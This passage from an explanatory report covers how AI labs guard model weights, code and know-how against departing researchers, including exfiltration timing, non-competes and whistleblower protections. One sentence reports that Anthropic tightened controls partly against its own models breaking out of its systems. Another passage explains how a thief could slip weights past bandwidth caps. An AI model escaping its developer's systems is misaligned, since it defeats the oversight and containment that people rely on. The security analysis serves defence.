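| Unnamed employee, OpenAI | Alleged: some files on the last day | Forensic work for another lawsuit | Only if it ran to the end | No findings; Apple found no files |
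| Chang Liu, Apple | Alleged: weeks after departure | Messages with a colleague | No | Denied; suit pending in October 2026 |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Alleged: while employed, with no resignation | Staff found the device | No | Charged |

Any percentage drawn from this table depends on how the period is defined. The dates are precise enough to count for five of the people (all but Tan and Alfozan). Three of the five allegedly removed something in the 30 days before departure. If the period instead runs from 30 days before notice to the last day, Ding's December upload also counts, and the total rises to four.

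These five are not a random sample of thieves, because they include only cases that employers discovered and took to court or to the FBI. Even if they were, three out of five would be consistent with a true share anywhere between 15% and 95%.

The cases aren't independent either. Three of the seven rows come from a single dispute between Apple and OpenAI, and OpenAI found the alleged last-day transfer only because it was already being sued. Two companies examining each other's former staff will find things that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

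The table also can't show what share of leavers steal. Apple says that OpenAI employs more than 400 of its former staff, and Apple has sued two of them. Two out of 400 is 0.5%, but this isn't a reliable theft rate because a court may clear both, and Apple alleges that others took material too. xAI's list of eight can't provide a reliable rate either, because xAI chose whom to include. Calculating a real rate would require examining the records of every leaver, including the hundreds whom nobody has accused.

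## What differs when an AI researcher joins a rival lab

Most of the thieves in CERT's files took things that would fit on a CD or in an email. A researcher who moves between AI labs can take model weights, source code, short documents such as training settings and experimental results, and knowledge in memory. Weights may fill a terabyte, while a settings file can be smaller than a photograph and a remembered result needs no storage, so a control that works well for one may do nothing for another.

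*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. A lab can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but insights are also found in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Someone who steals weights has a working model at once, while a person who steals an insight needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to use it, but can then apply it to every model they train.

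Know-how is probably worth more to a rival lab than model weights. The rival already has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. It also has its own models, and would struggle to explain where another lab's model came from. The weights would matter more to a criminal group or a government with no comparable model.

### Why a cap on outbound data works only for weights

Suppose that data can leave a lab at 10 megabytes a second, and that the lab then cuts this to a hundredth. Dividing an invented but plausible size for each kind of material by the speed gives the time a thief would need:

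| Material | Size | At 10 megabytes a second | At 0.1 megabytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 28 hours | 116 days |
| Source code | 500 megabytes | 50 seconds | 83 minutes |
| Settings file | 20 kilobytes | 0.002 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Knowledge in memory | No file | No transfer | No transfer |

At the lower speed, security staff would have almost four months to notice someone sending out the weights, but little more than an hour to notice the code. To stretch the code transfer to a full day, the lab would have to limit outbound traffic to about 6 kilobytes a second, roughly dial-up speed, and hardly anyone could work. The settings file can be sent in an instant at any usable speed, and it is small enough to pass CERT's sample email rule.

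A cap on network traffic doesn't fully protect even the weights. A thief could store each number in 4 bits instead of 16, which would cut the terabyte to 250 gigabytes and the 28 hours to seven, though the model might perform less well. The thief could instead spread the full terabyte over 60 days, averaging 0.19 megabytes a second, or 2% of the cap. The lab therefore has to add up what each system sends over weeks, as well as watch for bursts. The cap also won't stop anyone from carrying a disk out of the building.

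### Does the harm wait until the researcher leaves?

Whoever receives a copy of a model's weights can run it the same day and make more copies. CERT bases its procedure on the assumption that most of the harm comes after the thief has left, which is wrong for weights. Finding the transfer in a review a week later may help investigators, but it is too late to keep the model secret. Labs do better to let very few people read the weights and to limit how much data can leave the systems that hold them.

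The procedure works best for source code. A researcher who copies code for a new job usually has little use for it before starting, so a lab that finds the copy before the researcher's last day may prevent most of the harm. Limiting access helps less, because researchers need the code they work on and often have a working copy on their laptops.

Short documents are harder to protect because their size won't attract attention, so a reviewer has to recognise them by their labels or contents. A researcher may keep a settings file for the new job, but could also send it to a friend at a rival who uses it in a training run the following week. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security, the third of which is meant to stop insiders as well as criminal gangs. At that level, a lab labels documents by sensitivity, restricts screenshots and copying to the clipboard, and divides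 its research into compartments that only listed people can open. These limits work even if the researcher never resigns.

Logs don't record what a researcher remembers. The harm can begin before the researcher gives notice, if they describe unpublished results in a job interview. Some of the most valuable ideas are simple enough to pass on in conversation. Experts at RAND's workshop said that the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

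Researchers also know things that nobody has written down. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that the most coveted researchers bring judgement about which ideas to pursue and experience of running enormous experiments. Someone who knows that an expensive approach failed could save a new employer months of work without sharing any documents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that former employees may not realise that something they know is proprietary.

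A lab can limit what each researcher learns. After that, it has to rely on the researcher's restraint, a delay before the new job, and the conduct of the new employer. The 20 experts RAND consulted judged that even the weakest class of attacker, an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, could feasibly get information from a former employee. Their ratings are opinions rather than counts of incidents, but they are plausible because getting a former employee to talk takes no technical skill.

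### What labs have published about their controls

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which concentrates on weights and describes more than 100 new controls. One control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. As the table above explains, the files are so large that a slow connection gives staff time to notice a theft. Anthropic called this limit preliminary and said it expected to lower it enough to make undetected theft very difficult.

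Another control requires a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights. The employee must also log in with a physical security key and give a reason, and the permission expires automatically. This control's advantage over a leaver review is that it applies every day of someone's employment.

In a footnote, Anthropic says that the standard as a whole covers "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process weights, but not "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can ask for it temporarily. A departing researcher who trains models would probably be in the second group. The controls would still make theft harder for that person, but Anthropic didn't promise that they would be enough to prevent it.

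Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company also cut the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that contain weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic was worried about outside attackers and its own models breaking out of its systems, not departing employees in particular, but blocking outbound traffic helps against all three.

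Most public information about OpenAI's controls comes from the press. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relays a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that the company had tightened its control of sensitive information and its vetting of staff. According to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, OpenAI keeps its most sensitive technology on computers that never connect to the internet, and its other systems need explicit approval to reach outside networks.

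OpenAI also divided its research into compartments, which some staff found almost impossible to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. The company later refined the approach. RAND's experts mostly agreed that strict compartments protect insights and slow research, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth slowing the research.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. An embargo makes departing researchers more valuable to rivals, since they know results that rivals can't yet read. It may also encourage researchers to leave. Analysts at Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff, think the tighter publication rules may have made DeepMind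 less attractive to people who want to publish.

### How often researchers move, and with whom

Nolan reports Zeki's analysis of 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. The analysis relies on public information, so it may miss some people. In 2025, Meta hired three researchers or advanced engineers for each one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Anthropic hired 22. DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about two in the third quarter of 2026.

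These ratios give a rough idea of how many people leave. According to Zeki, research and engineering staff have grown by an average of about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic since 2022. If those averages held in 2025, departures that year equalled about 21% of the research and engineering staff OpenAI had at the start of the year, and about 7% of Anthropic's. The true rates could differ a good deal, because some of the leavers would have joined during the year and growth may have been faster or slower than average.

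The venture capital firm SignalFire had earlier found a similar order among the labs. Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, DeepMind 78% and OpenAI 67%, according to Fortune (2025).

In the 12 months before Zeki's analysis, 60% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind joined one of three direct competitors (25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI). Joining a rival is therefore weak evidence of theft. Suppose 2% of leavers steal, as at the invented company with 300 leavers. Even if all the thieves joined one of these three rivals, only 3.3% of the leavers who joined those rivals would be thieves.

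Some researchers leave in groups. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three senior colleagues to found a start-up, Discovery Loop. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June, and two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed. By August, 13 of the 29 people who wrote the AlphaFold2 paper had left DeepMind, though not all at once. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that unusually many people were starting companies and "bringing some of their friends with them".

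Researchers who leave together can take knowledge that none of them has alone. One may know how a lab prepares its data, another how it keeps a large training run stable, and a third which experiments failed. Dividing knowledge into compartments protects a lab less well if one person from each compartment joins the same start-up. A reviewer who examines each leaver separately could also miss a pattern, such as three colleagues each downloading a different part of one project.

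Colleagues who work well together have good reasons to leave together, and they may share a complaint about their employer, so a group departure isn't evidence of a plot. If a lab searched the logs of everyone who had worked with a recent leaver, it would be treating friendship as a sign of guilt. It would be fairer and cheaper for the lab to compare its reviews of people who have resigned.

### Notice, non-competes and garden leave

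Nobody seems to have published figures on how much notice AI researchers give. Three engineers in the recent court cases gave between four days' and about two weeks' notice, but these cases are too few and too unusual to show what is normal. Employment in California is generally "at will", so an employee can leave without notice.

California also bans nearly all non-compete clauses, the contract terms that stop someone from joining a competitor for a set time. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains a person from practicing a lawful profession, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024, state law has also barred employers from trying to enforce non-competes signed in another state. A federal rule would have banned most non-competes nationwide, but a court in Texas set it aside in 2024, before it took effect.

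A researcher in San Francisco can resign and start at a rival the same day. The old employer can still sue over stolen secrets, including ones the researcher memorised instead of copying. But Californian courts won't stop people from changing jobs merely because they know secrets they would find hard to ignore. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act similarly bars judges from restricting someone's new job merely because of what that person knows.

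AI companies are turning to the courts because they have few other ways to protect their work, according to lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*. A California lab can't count on having time for a review after a researcher gives notice, so it depends on the lookback through the researcher's earlier activity and on controls that apply all year.

British law gives employers more time. Courts there can enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than is reasonably necessary to protect the employer's legitimate interests. An employer can also put a departing employee on garden leave.

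Google DeepMind, which is based in London, reportedly uses non-competes. heise's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*, which summarises a Business Insider report, cites two former employees as saying that six-month non-competes were common, including for some people working on Google's Gemini models. Senior researchers' non-competes lasted a year. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes the year as paid garden leave. Google called its terms standard for the market.

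A review that counts back from the last day of employment can miss copying by a researcher who was on garden leave. For example, a researcher in London might give notice on 1 March, lose access that day and stay on garden leave until 31 August. The 60 days before departure would run from 2 July to 30 August, when the researcher had no access to files, so a search of that period would miss anything copied in February. If the lab deletes its logs after 90 days and doesn't look until August, the February records will be gone. A lab that uses garden leave should count back from the day access ended and save the logs at once.

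### The case for and against delaying moves

A delay before joining a rival is one of the few measures that make what a researcher remembers less useful, because knowledge of a fast-moving field goes out of date. RAND's report cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, reaching the same level would take about 59% as much computing power after a six-month delay and about 35% after a year.

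Those are averages, and some insights give a lab an advantage for weeks and others for years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say an insight can lose its value when a better method replaces it or when somebody else discovers it independently. A standard six months would be too long for many researchers and too short for a few.

A delay also gives the old employer time to investigate. xAI found the upload it attributes to Li only eight days before he was due to start at OpenAI. With a six-month delay, it could have gone to court before he began. But a delay can't undo copying done before the researcher gave notice, and it doesn't stop a researcher on garden leave from talking to friends.

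Much of the harm from notice periods and non-competes falls on researchers, whose skills go out of date during a year away and who may miss the period when their work would have mattered most. An employer that can delay its staff from joining a rival also has less reason to treat them well. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who now works at Microsoft, wrote in 2025 that DeepMind staff contacted him every week to ask how to escape their notice periods and non-competes. Microsoft competes for the same people, so he had a stake in the issue. Critics cited by TechRepublic warned that such clauses could push researchers abroad.

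The wider benefits of mobility are harder to measure but well established. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) reviews earlier research showing that companies gain technical know-how by recruiting engineers from more knowledgeable competitors, known as "learning by hiring", and that limits on mobility reduce how much outside knowledge companies can absorb. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's refusal to enforce non-competes helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology cluster around Boston, because engineers carried ideas from company to company.

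The spread of AI know-how can itself be dangerous. A researcher who changes labs might bring a method for making models safer, or one that makes it easier for non-experts to build weapons. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on whether the spread of general improvements is good for society, and call the question highly contested. A non-compete is a blunt way to limit the danger, because it delays safety researchers for as long as everyone else.

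Employers can also restrict moves without a formal non-compete. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites legal research on confidentiality agreements that cover far more than genuine secrets and so discourage people from using their general skills in another job. RAND has proposed a separate agreement for each research compartment, which could help by specifying more exactly what researchers must keep confidential.

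A delay before joining a rival is easiest to justify when it is short, fully paid, and limited to the few people who know a lab's most important recent results, in places where the law allows it. Applying it to all technical staff would keep hundreds of people from starting new jobs even though they know little that a rival couldn't work out for itself.

### What the hiring lab can do

Once researchers leave, their old employer can no longer see what they do. The new employer interviews them, gives them a laptop and decides what they work on, so it is in the best position to stop them from using a rival's secrets. But it also stands to gain from what they know, so it has the least reason to look closely.

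Lawsuits supply some of the missing incentive. Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reports that in August 2026 Apple told the court that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information when they joined OpenAI, and alleged "misappropriation at the organizational level". OpenAI denies the allegations and has since countersued, as Hines (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires back at Apple with trade secrets countersuit*. A ban on non-competes doesn't protect the hiring company, as an employment lawyer said of Ontario's ban in Canadian HR Reporter's *OpenAI trades lawsuit puts spotlight on competitor hiring* (2026).

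The hiring lab's duties begin at the interview. Asking about past work is routine, as the judge in xAI's suit against OpenAI accepted, but an interviewer can keep to published papers, general methods and problems written for the interview. An interviewer who asks about unpublished results, the settings of a current training run or failed experiments invites the candidate to disclose secrets. A lab could ban candidates from showing slides about unpublished work, which would also protect the lab from later claims about what it saw.

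Once the hiring lab makes an offer, it should tell the researcher in writing to bring no files, return every device and recruit no colleagues while still employed. It should also tell them not to delete anything on their own initiative. Wiping old work files from a home computer can look to the former employer like destruction of evidence, though the researcher may think it is the honest thing to do. A lawyer can arrange for the files' return and keep a record of it.

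Recruits may ask a chatbot for advice, and their current employer may be able to read the conversation. According to Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move*, the hospitality company Dorsia alleges that a senior engineer planned his move to a rival on a Claude account that Dorsia paid for, and that he ignored the chatbot's warning that he would be "toast" if he took confidential information.

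After the recruit starts, the lab can block personal cloud accounts and memory sticks on work laptops, and search new code and documents for a rival's name or copyright notices. These checks would catch careless copying but not a file that someone had retyped or renamed. An engineer who opens a suspicious file may also learn the rival's secret, so the software should lock the file and alert an outside lawyer, who can look at it without passing its contents to the research team.

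None of this stops someone from using what they remember. At most, a hiring lab can give the recruit different work for the first few months, so that a person who tuned training runs at one lab doesn't immediately tune them at another. The lab would then go without much of the expertise it hired the person for, so few labs are likely to do this without pressure from a court.

### People who leave over safety concerns

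Some researchers leave because they think their employer is taking dangerous risks, and their last weeks can look much like a thief's. They may open safety reports from other teams, save copies of test results and email a lawyer from a personal account. A reviewer who sees only the logs could easily flag these researchers, and colleagues who hear about it may keep their own concerns to themselves.

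Leaving can already be costly for researchers who object to a lab's conduct. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit papers threatened to take back shares that departing staff had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it dropped the terms. A long garden leave also makes these researchers wait months before doing safety work at another lab.

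Several laws protect disclosures to the authorities:

| Law | What it protects | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Defend Trade Secrets Act (US, 2016) | Disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law | Doesn't cover the press, or dangers that break no law |
| Rule 21F-17 (US Securities and Exchange Commission) | Contacting the Commission about possible breaches of securities law, whatever a confidentiality agreement says | Only securities law |
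| Labor Code section 1102.5 (California) | Reporting a suspected breach of law to a government agency or to a manager who can act on it | Needs a suspected breach of law |
| Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (California, in force since January 2026) | Reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people in the company | Only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents |
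| Public Interest Disclosure Act (Britain, 1998) | Reporting matters such as crimes or dangers to health and safety to an employer, a lawyer or a designated regulator | Stricter conditions for going to the press |

The newest of these laws fills a gap, since much of what worries AI researchers breaks no law. But it covers only some staff, and it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An engineer outside the safety team who notices a smaller danger has much less protection.

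The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects reporting suspected wrongdoing to an official or a lawyer. It less clearly protects copying the documents beforehand, especially when someone takes many more than the report requires. A researcher who hands ten relevant pages to a lawyer faces much less legal risk than one who uploads a whole project to a personal account and sorts through it later.

With care, a lab can run leaver reviews without frightening off staff who want to report concerns. RAND treats the two as compatible, since the second of the five levels in its framework includes both formal exit procedures and protected channels for reporting security concerns. Staff have less reason to make private copies of documents if they can send them to an independent person inside the company or to an outside lawyer paid for by the lab. Confidentiality agreements and exit papers should state the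 legal protections in plain words. American employers have a financial reason to do this, because under the Defend Trade Secrets Act an employer that doesn't give an employee the notice of immunity can't claim extra damages or legal fees from that employee.

Reviewers of a departing employee's messages should not open those sent to regulators or to the company's own reporting channel. They can't keep a complete list of private lawyers, so someone outside the company should check any flagged message that might be to one. The search should go back equally far for every departing employee, because a longer search for people who have complained would look like retaliation, and might well be. Each year, the lab could have an outsider compare the searches of people who had complained with those of people who hadn't.

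The most important choice is who serves as data owner, the person who judges whether a departing employee had a good reason to copy a file. If a researcher saved test results because a research lead had ignored them, the lab can't let that lead decide whether saving them was theft.
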